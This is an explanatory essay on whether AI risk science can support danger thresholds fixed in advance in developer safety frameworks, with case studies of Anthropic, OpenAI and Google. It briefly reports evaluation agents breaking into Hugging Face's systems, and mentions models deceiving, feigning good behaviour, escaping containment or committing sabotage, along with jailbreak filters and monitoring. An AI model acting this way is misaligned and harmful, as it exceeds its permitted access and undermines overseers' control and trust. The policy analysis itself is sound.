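# Whether the science of AI risk is mature enough to fix danger thresholds in advance

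## What does it mean to fix an AI risk threshold in advance?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Many of these companies have also published what they will do if a future model has such abilities. These promises are called if-then commitments. If a model has a stated capability, stated protections must be in place; otherwise, the developer delays release or further training. A developer sets out its commitments and testing plans in a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A threshold is the point at which a commitment takes effect. Fixing it in advance means setting it before anyone knows whether a model will reach it, and people disagree about whether anyone understands AI risk well enough to do that.

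The practice dates from September 2023. Under the approach set out in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer says which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, tests for anything beyond them, and pauses if the protections fall behind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had already been advising companies privately. A week earlier, Anthropic (2023) had announced its own policy, which it credited to METR's thinking and described as its "current best guess". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by the middle of 2024. In May of that year, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds for severe risk (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least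 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of them announced that year. Some of this is now law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them and mitigate what it calls systemic risks, and California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026.

### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, worked through one example at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The example's five parts are a danger, a test, a score that counts as crossing the threshold, a set of protections, and someone who decides.

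Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. An expert could probably coach a novice remotely through conversation, photographs and video. If an AI model could do the same, every malicious person with access to it could get that help. This is a threat model, an account of who causes a harm, by which steps, and where AI changes the odds. Karnofsky considers a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. He sets the threshold where the AI model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

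In the ideal experiment, researchers would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment. The nearest substitute is a laboratory study in which novices attempt the hardest steps with a harmless organism. Researchers can also have a human expert stand in for the future model over chat, which shows where novices get stuck and produces transcripts for building quicker tests. The cheapest tests are sets of questions on biology and chemistry, and these made up most of the testing at the time.

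The comparison between the two groups measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. In an invented example, 3 in 100 novices complete a task with the internet and 12 in 100 complete it with the model. The uplift is 9 percentage points, or a factor of four. Readers need to know which measure a developer is reporting, because four times a very small success rate may still be very small.

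The score is the weakest part of the example, because the 10 per cent figure applies to the experiment that nobody can run, and Karnofsky offers no way to convert it into marks on a biology quiz. A poor quiz result is reassuring, since answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, but for the same reason a good result is only weak evidence that a model can give that guidance. Developers who rely on easy tests therefore tend to leave a buffer by promising to act when a model seems near the dangerous capability, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

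If the model crosses the threshold, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The conditions specify outcomes and leave the choice of technique open. The safeguards are then tested, usually by a red team (a group whose job is to try to defeat them), to see whether they achieve those outcomes.

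In a voluntary framework, the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and judges whether its own protections are sufficient, although some frameworks involve the board of directors or provide for outside audits. Karnofsky did not think this arrangement could last. He expected voluntary promises to fail under commercial pressure and wanted regulators to take over once the methods had proved practical.

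### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Karnofsky's line is a capability threshold, a line drawn at what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish it from two other kinds that people often confuse with it. (OpenAI's first framework used the words "risk thresholds" for what were really levels of capability.)

A risk threshold specifies how much expected or probable harm is too much. Older industries have many of them. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Both figures limit the probability of harm rather than what an aircraft or a reactor can do.

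A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can easily count computation and forecast it before training begins, which no one can do for capability or risk. But computation is only indirectly related to harm. Koessler and colleagues accept compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but not as a basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

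Capability is closer to harm, but it doesn't determine how much harm to expect. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm of a success. Suppose again that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 3 to 12 per cent, this time with a real weapon. If one such novice makes an attempt every five years, the model adds 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one makes an attempt every thousand years, it adds 0.009 points. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a risk threshold set at a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe above the level without AI. If we read this as a yearly limit, the same model with the same test scores adds 180 times the permitted risk in the first case and just under the limit in the second.

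Koessler and colleagues would like developers to start with a risk threshold and use a threat model to work out the capability at which the risk would become too great. They advise against applying the risk threshold mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. For everyday decisions they recommend the capability threshold, because testers can at least measure capability, if imperfectly.

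### Fixing the line, the test or the consequence

Fixing a threshold in advance can mean setting the threshold itself, the test for whether a model has reached it, or the consequence of reaching it. A developer can set any one of these and leave the others open.

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set one danger threshold as a number and described another only in words. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and defined the third, ASL-3, partly by autonomy and partly by misuse. A model met the autonomy threshold if it achieved a 50 per cent success rate on tasks listed in an appendix, which were meant to show early signs that it could replicate itself, so the policy specified both the threshold and the test. A model met the misuse threshold if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines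 and textbooks, but the tests for biological weapons were still in development. Meeting either threshold required tighter security before training continued and stronger safeguards before release.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI left other questions open. Google DeepMind's first framework described levels of dangerous capability and listed possible protections, but, as Karnofsky noted in his Carnegie Endowment primer, the company would decide case by case which protections went with which level. OpenAI tied each level to a consequence. It would deploy only models that rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop further only those that rated "high" or lower, but what counted as "high" was open to interpretation.

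Even a number leaves some room. Under Anthropic's first policy a model that reached the score would trigger a pause and an analysis, and the analysis might conclude that the test had been too cautious. In that case the company would write a new test and amend the policy, with the approval of its board, before training resumed. The listed autonomy tasks did not in fact last long. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had replaced them, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first. It believed that the new tasks made for a stronger assessment, which may well be true. But an outsider had to take the company's word for it, and a threshold fixed in advance is supposed to make that unnecessary. (The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.)

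### When is the science mature enough?

Supporters of early thresholds admit that the science behind them is young, so calling it immature does little to settle the debate. It is more useful to break maturity into five conditions that someone could check for a particular danger: researchers know the routes to harm; a test tracks the capability; evidence links the test result to harm; testers know how large their error is; and someone has decided how much harm is too much.

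Knowing the routes to harm means having a threat model detailed enough for outside specialists to criticize. In December 2024, Karnofsky proposed six capability thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, ranging from weapons advice to the automation of AI research, and conceded that none of them yet had an in-depth public threat model. The threat model need not cover everything that could go wrong. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete list for so general a technology, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios.

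A test can understate or overstate a model's capability. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, or do well because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. This also suggests a way to check tests that are easier to run, which are useful if models that fail them also fail the limit eval.

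A test can measure a capability well without showing how that capability would affect the world. By the time of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, for example, a model reached the company's autonomy threshold by passing half the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. IAPS objected that such a threshold is hard to translate into risk to society. More generally, Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

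METR warned at the outset that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught dangers without constantly raising false alarms. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to allow for error with a numerical safety margin. The company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computation, and it aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would then be at most two-thirds of the way to danger by the next. This scheme depends on knowing where the one-sixth point lies. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed around the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict that margin with confidence.

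Developers have already acted on this kind of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a threshold's protections because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, though it has not shown this.

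The remaining condition is a decision about how much harm is too much, which is a value judgement that science cannot settle. The British nuclear regulator can use research to check whether a plant keeps the risk of death below 1 in 10,000 a year, but not to establish that 1 in 10,000 is the right figure. For AI, Koessler and colleagues list three choices to be made: how to weigh possible harms against benefits, how much the cost of protections should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Karnofsky made his own choice when he looked for threats with a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and he thought the general public should have a say in such figures. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them. Most frameworks do not state them openly, so a reader has to use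 the developer's chosen protections to infer how much risk it accepts.

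## Why fix thresholds before the science is settled?

Supporters of early thresholds don't want to wait until a danger meets all five conditions. They worry less about setting a threshold slightly too high or too low than about who will judge a bad result, and when.

Suppose a company has spent six months training a model. It has told customers to expect a launch in three weeks, and a rival has just released something better. Then the company's biology team reports that the model scored 55 on a test where earlier models scored 30. If the company hasn't already decided what score is too high, it must work out what 55 means when it has the most to gain from releasing the model.

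The case for setting a threshold early is that a delay is easier to promise while it is still hypothetical. Once the result arrives, delaying means losing revenue, and the people who would have to order the delay may be the same people who promised the launch. This pressure tends to push their judgement towards release, even if nobody lies. They can find many reasons not to worry about a high score: the questions were too easy, the model had seen similar ones, the safeguards will catch the worst requests, or a competitor will release the same capability anyway. Any of these may be true, but a company that wants to release will look harder for them than for reasons to be alarmed.

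A threshold fixed in advance doesn't stop anyone from reasoning this way, but it makes the reasoning easier to see. If the company had published a promise to add protections at a score of 50, it would now have to explain why 50 was wrong. Staff, journalists and regulators could ask why it noticed the mistake only after the model scored 55.

Supporters conclude that a rough line is better than none, which is the step in their argument that most needs defending. A rough line will often be wrong. But someone who draws it without knowing where it belongs may set it too high or too low, while a company judging its own finished model will mostly err towards release, and those errors add up from one model to the next. This defence fails if the company draws the original line with the same bias, for instance by picking a score it doesn't expect any model to reach. It also fails if the line is so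 low that harmless models keep crossing it and everyone learns to ignore the warnings.

A threshold with serious consequences also gives the company a reason to find that its model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, came to see this as a problem with the old policy. He wrote in February 2026 that it would have put constant pressure on the company to argue that its models were below the thresholds or its protections were adequate. So a threshold may only shift the rationalising from whether a model is dangerous to whether it has crossed the threshold. The second question is narrower and easier for an outsider to check, provided that the company has also fixed the test in advance.

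In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) call thresholds one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a release. But they don't think companies should set the thresholds alone. They see no good reason to treat AI developers differently from makers of food and medicines, who aren't the sole judges of whether their own products are safe.

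### Benefits before anyone crosses the line

A threshold may be useful long before a model reaches it, because people can agree on it without agreeing on when, or whether, that will happen. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky presented if-then commitments partly as a compromise between people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI models will soon give expert weapons advice will expect the commitment to produce strong protections soon, while someone who thinks they never will can expect it to require little more than some testing.

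The commitment also gives people a definite target. Test designers know which capability to detect, and a company that expects a model to have it in two years can work backwards to the staff and security it will need. Anthropic reported that its security team and several others had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the ASL-3 safeguards. If developers can release powerful models only with strong protections, they may also start competing on those protections, which Karnofsky called a race to the top. A badly placed threshold would motivate a company about as much as a good one, so this argument supports having thresholds more than trusting any particular one.

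Karnofsky also saw voluntary commitments as a draft for regulation, and to some extent they have become one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) applies parts of the company's voluntary framework to its legal duties in California and the EU. But by February 2026, Karnofsky thought regulators had mostly adopted the idea of having a framework and had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. Some of his readers disagreed, pointing to the EU's code of practice, under which companies should proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable.

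### Waiting is also a choice

Critics often find AI frameworks thin compared with safety rules in older industries. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts the comparison but draws a different lesson. American nuclear regulators can quantify risk partly because they focus on a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators look at a medicine's effects on health indicators they chose beforehand. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so the list of possible harms is longer and much vaguer.

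The evidence is also missing because the worry is about future systems. Researchers have no such systems to study, no past incidents and no accident rates, and more effort may not fix that. They may not get good answers until models that clearly pose the danger exist, and by then the danger may be serious. Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could easily take decades, as it did in other industries.

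If Karnofsky is right, waiting for the science is risky whichever side proposes it. Some people want to stop AI development until risk management can give high assurance, and others want development to continue without rules until the science is ready. Either wait might last decades. He recommends that developers instead write commitments the way technology companies build products, by publishing a rough version early, trying it, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in early versions and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open.

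He admits that governments can't easily work like this, because every change to a law means another political fight. They could instead require companies to have outside audits while leaving the details open, or set up expert institutes with limited powers. (The article discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

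This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it is in tension with the argument about pressure. A company learns faster if it can easily change its threshold, but that also makes temptation harder to resist. Supporters of early thresholds usually want both fast learning and resistance to temptation, and the experience of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that these are hard to combine.

### Anthropic's protections in 2025

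When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put its ASL-3 protections in place. According to Newman and colleagues, these include defences against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic activated the protections as a precaution, in what it calls the zone of ambiguity, where evidence can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

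Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance to jailbreaks without a written policy. By his account, its researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to detect and block dangerous exchanges, largely because of pressure from the policy.

Much of the work fell to people outside research. Engineers had to run the filters inside Anthropic's products without making them too slow or expensive. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decided who should be exempt. Companies that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy set out for all of them what the company was trying to achieve, and it gave one officer the job of following up.

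Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how it had met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues consider changing a safeguard, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update. Supporters hope that public reporting will influence everyday decisions in this way.

All of this comes from one insider with strong ties to the company, and we can't know what would have happened in 2025 without the policy. Still, Karnofsky doesn't claim that it was a complete success. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved so much effort, since the researchers might have found something better to do. He is less positive about security, because staff interpreted the ASL-3 standard either as achievable but not very ambitious, or as ambitious but out of reach.

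The higher levels were even harder to meet. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The company would then have needed to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its work so much that the effect would be similar. He concluded that written goals motivate a company best when they are ambitious but achievable. This conclusion is awkward for supporters of early thresholds, who need companies to comply even when doing so harms them most.

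Google's experience suggests that a buffer can help. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had triggered an early-warning alert for cyberattacks, which Google had set below the actual threshold. Newman and colleagues write that Google thought a revised model might reach the threshold within months, and that it sped up its work on protections before any model did. They still found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

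### OpenAI's Critical threshold and Astra

OpenAI faced a more demanding commitment in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must cover development as well as release. An internal advisory group recommends what is sufficient, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

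The clause therefore fixed a threshold and an immediate consequence, but not the protections that would allow work to resume. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

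The threshold doesn't account for all the measures OpenAI took that summer, because the company also had another emergency. Agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but the break-in led OpenAI to tighten security across its research. Two of its posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), make it possible to separate most of the measures by cause.

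| What OpenAI paused or restricted | Main reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Both events, and the need for safer training environments | Until 28 August |
| Work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Possible Critical capability | Until each piece of work complied; much was still on hold on 18 August |
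| Use of Astra with tools without monitoring | Possible Critical capability | From 7 August |
| Advanced cybersecurity work with the released model | Critical designation | Initially open to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow |

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it monitored. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements.

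OpenAI also seems to have read its own threshold strictly. When it formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the expert assessments it described covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI could have argued that this fell short of "many" critical systems, but it didn't, and it had started to act weeks earlier, when it only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold. However, the Hugging Face break-in had left OpenAI under heavy scrutiny, which may have made that argument harder to make.

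The required response was looser than the threshold. The clause called for a halt, but some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements and continued. That was consistent with the wording if OpenAI had by then specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had. In August it was still defining and introducing security requirements for its research. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. They may well have been, but OpenAI decided what "sufficient" meant while a valuable model was waiting, which early commitments are supposed to prevent.

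### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Neither case shows what a company would have done without a written threshold. A better test would compare similar models from two developers, only one of which had a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents the April 2026 releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as such a test.

OpenAI's framework has a "High" level, below Critical, for models that can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, set up a trusted-access programme and published its test results. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. An earlier version of its policy named cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold for later, and the February 2026 rewrite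 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and they attribute the companies' different responses to OpenAI's written threshold.

The two models were close in ability, at least on the test that the paper relies on most, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10. The paper's figure of 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview comes from a later evaluation. The difference between 2 and 3 successes means very little with so few attempts, because a result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

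However, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though it had no threshold that required this, so the comparison can't show that a written threshold determined how careful a company was. The paper also slightly oversimplifies the case of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch since then, so its response began before GPT-5.5.

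OpenAI's written threshold made its decision easier to check. An outsider could see which level the company had applied, what evidence it had used and what it was required to do. Anthropic's restrictions may have been just as strict or stricter, but no cyber threshold in its policy would have prevented the company from lifting them a week later.

### Can a company bind itself?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the idea that it would delay development and release as needed to meet its safety targets. It instead offered recommendations for the whole industry, regular reports on risk and a roadmap of protections it planned to build. The rewrite prompted the objection that a company hasn't promised anything if it can change its promise whenever it likes.

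One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as tying the company to the mast, like Ulysses before he passed the Sirens. This critic thought Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still considered pausing a good idea when the time came, and would otherwise change the policy. The text had never stated that condition, which the critic saw as the one that mattered. Another critic had expected the company to adjust its protections as it learned, but not to remove the if-then structure, which some people had relied on when choosing where to work.

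Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite, replied that a voluntary pause by one company was never the main aim. METR's original proposal and his own Carnegie Endowment primer had both allowed for escape clauses that would let a developer continue if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. But he wished Anthropic's first policy had sounded less like an unconditional promise. The critics thought this conceded the point, because they had understood the policy as an unconditional promise.

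His more general reply was that a commitment can influence a company without being unbreakable. Companies will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have publicly called necessary for safety. Changing the standard also takes effort. Karnofsky started pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year.

Both sides can find support in what happened. Anthropic kept the easier promise in May 2025 and removed the harder one before it came due. Embarrassment and internal friction were probably enough to get the filters built, but they delayed the later change by months at most. Critics could see from the old text exactly what Anthropic had given up, as supporters of early thresholds had predicted, but the criticism led to no penalty and the new policy stood.

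California law adds a limited penalty. As Anterola and colleagues note, it punishes a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that loosens its framework has less to comply with. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI says it needs a broader approach than the current framework. The new rules may be stricter, but OpenAI is writing them when it already knows how the old ones would restrict it.

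*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes instead that companies honour the commitments they would have made several years ago. Its example is a hypothetical list from 2020, under which developers would pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people or feign good behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. The essay claims that models have now done or nearly done all of these things. It argues that developers should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and companies have put them in place.

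The proposal is a useful reminder of how quickly people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. But it has a serious flaw as a rule for making decisions, because nobody wrote that list in 2020. Anyone who writes it today knows which lines models have crossed and can choose the lines to suit the conclusion, much as an executive could by picking a threshold after seeing the test score. Some of the imagined lines also look far too low in hindsight, since "some degree of agentic capabilities" would describe many ordinary commercial products. The frameworks that companies published in 2023 are a fairer record of what people feared beforehand, and OpenAI's already had a Critical level for models like Astra.

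## Why do critics say the science is too immature for fixed thresholds?

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and its staff spent two and a half years trying to work out whether its models had crossed the framework's thresholds. When the company rewrote the framework in February 2026, it said its staff often couldn't tell. The rewrite is therefore the critics' best first-hand evidence, although the state of the science was only one of Anthropic's reasons for it.

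Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models fell into a zone of ambiguity, where they had clearly come close to a threshold but the available tests couldn't establish whether they had passed it. In biology, its main example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run. The company can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the models pose little risk, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

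Whether a model could automate AI research was becoming just as hard to judge. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. But the company said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

### Anthropic gave up fixed tests before fixed consequences

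Anthropic had started to loosen its policy by October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In place of predefined tests, it required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

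The same revision demoted the original autonomy threshold to a checkpoint, so reaching it would prompt more testing but not automatically trigger protections. Anthropic had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later decided that the abilities this one covered didn't call for ASL-3 protections. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

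By February 2026, Anthropic had already stopped specifying its tests in advance. It next dropped its commitment to a fixed consequence. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

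| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and share the most worrying routes to harm with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded and well-staffed groups |
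| Enough access and autonomy for a model to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't commit such sabotage |
| Full automation or dramatic acceleration of the work of top research teams | Pursue research on extreme security, log all critical AI development and improve its alignment checks and red-teaming | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

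Anthropic expects its own plan to meet the industry recommendation for the weapons in the top row, but it won't promise any particular level of safety for the bottom row.

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research-automation threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one careless rival has a comparable model, or if Anthropic lacks information about what rivals are doing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

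Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old promise. Each report sets out threat models, evidence, protections and an overall judgement of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead. It also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

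One of these goals, which Anthropic set in February 2026, was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was specific, and the company could have failed to reach it. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result. The goal also measures how well the company tests its protections, not how dangerous its models are.

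### A threshold that keeps changing its meaning

Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times by July 2026. Better measurements would not have resolved the company's difficulties with the research-automation threshold, which suggests that some of the immaturity is conceptual.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that overall AI capabilities would advance twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. In April, version 3.1 adopted the first meaning.

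Doubling the rate of AI progress is very different from doubling researchers' output. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Researchers who got twice as much done might fall well short of that, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

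The next problem was whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Under version 3.4, from July, that would not count as crossing it, because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

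### No single line is both early and persuasive

When Karnofsky helped METR develop these policies, the hope was that a company would reach a threshold, show the world its evidence and win support for government action. He wrote in February 2026 that the tests had revealed less than expected. He now also thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

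A developer may become unable to show that its model is safe before the evidence of danger is good enough to convince a sceptical government. If it sets its threshold at the first point and pauses there, it has little evidence to show anyone, and Karnofsky fears that it will seem to be crying wolf. If it sets the threshold at the second point, it runs the risk in the meantime. The gap between the two may be very wide. More than nine months after activating the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk those protections addressed was high.

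Better tests would narrow this gap, and so would a more cautious audience. A government that required developers to prove their models safe would act at 40. Karnofsky blames a lack of political will as well as the tests, and some of his critics think Anthropic is partly responsible for that lack. One wanted the company to tell the public plainly that a pause is possible and desirable, since a leading developer can help create the political will it says is missing. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organization GovAI, make a milder complaint in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They argue that if the underlying problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation than it seems to be.

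### Severe consequences distort the verdict

A developer can tolerate ambiguous evidence when the protections are affordable. By Anthropic's account, it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, so it could activate them without knowing whether they were necessary. The protections expected at the next levels were harder to put in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organization, that describes RAND's highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

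Suppose a company's staff think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means adding some filters, 30 per cent is enough to act on. If it means pausing for two years, someone at the company will ask them to be 90 per cent sure, even though the evidence is the same.

Karnofsky says he felt this pressure as Anthropic prepared for the higher levels, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. That is somewhat reassuring, but the same pressure could also affect a person's judgment of which calls were reasonable.

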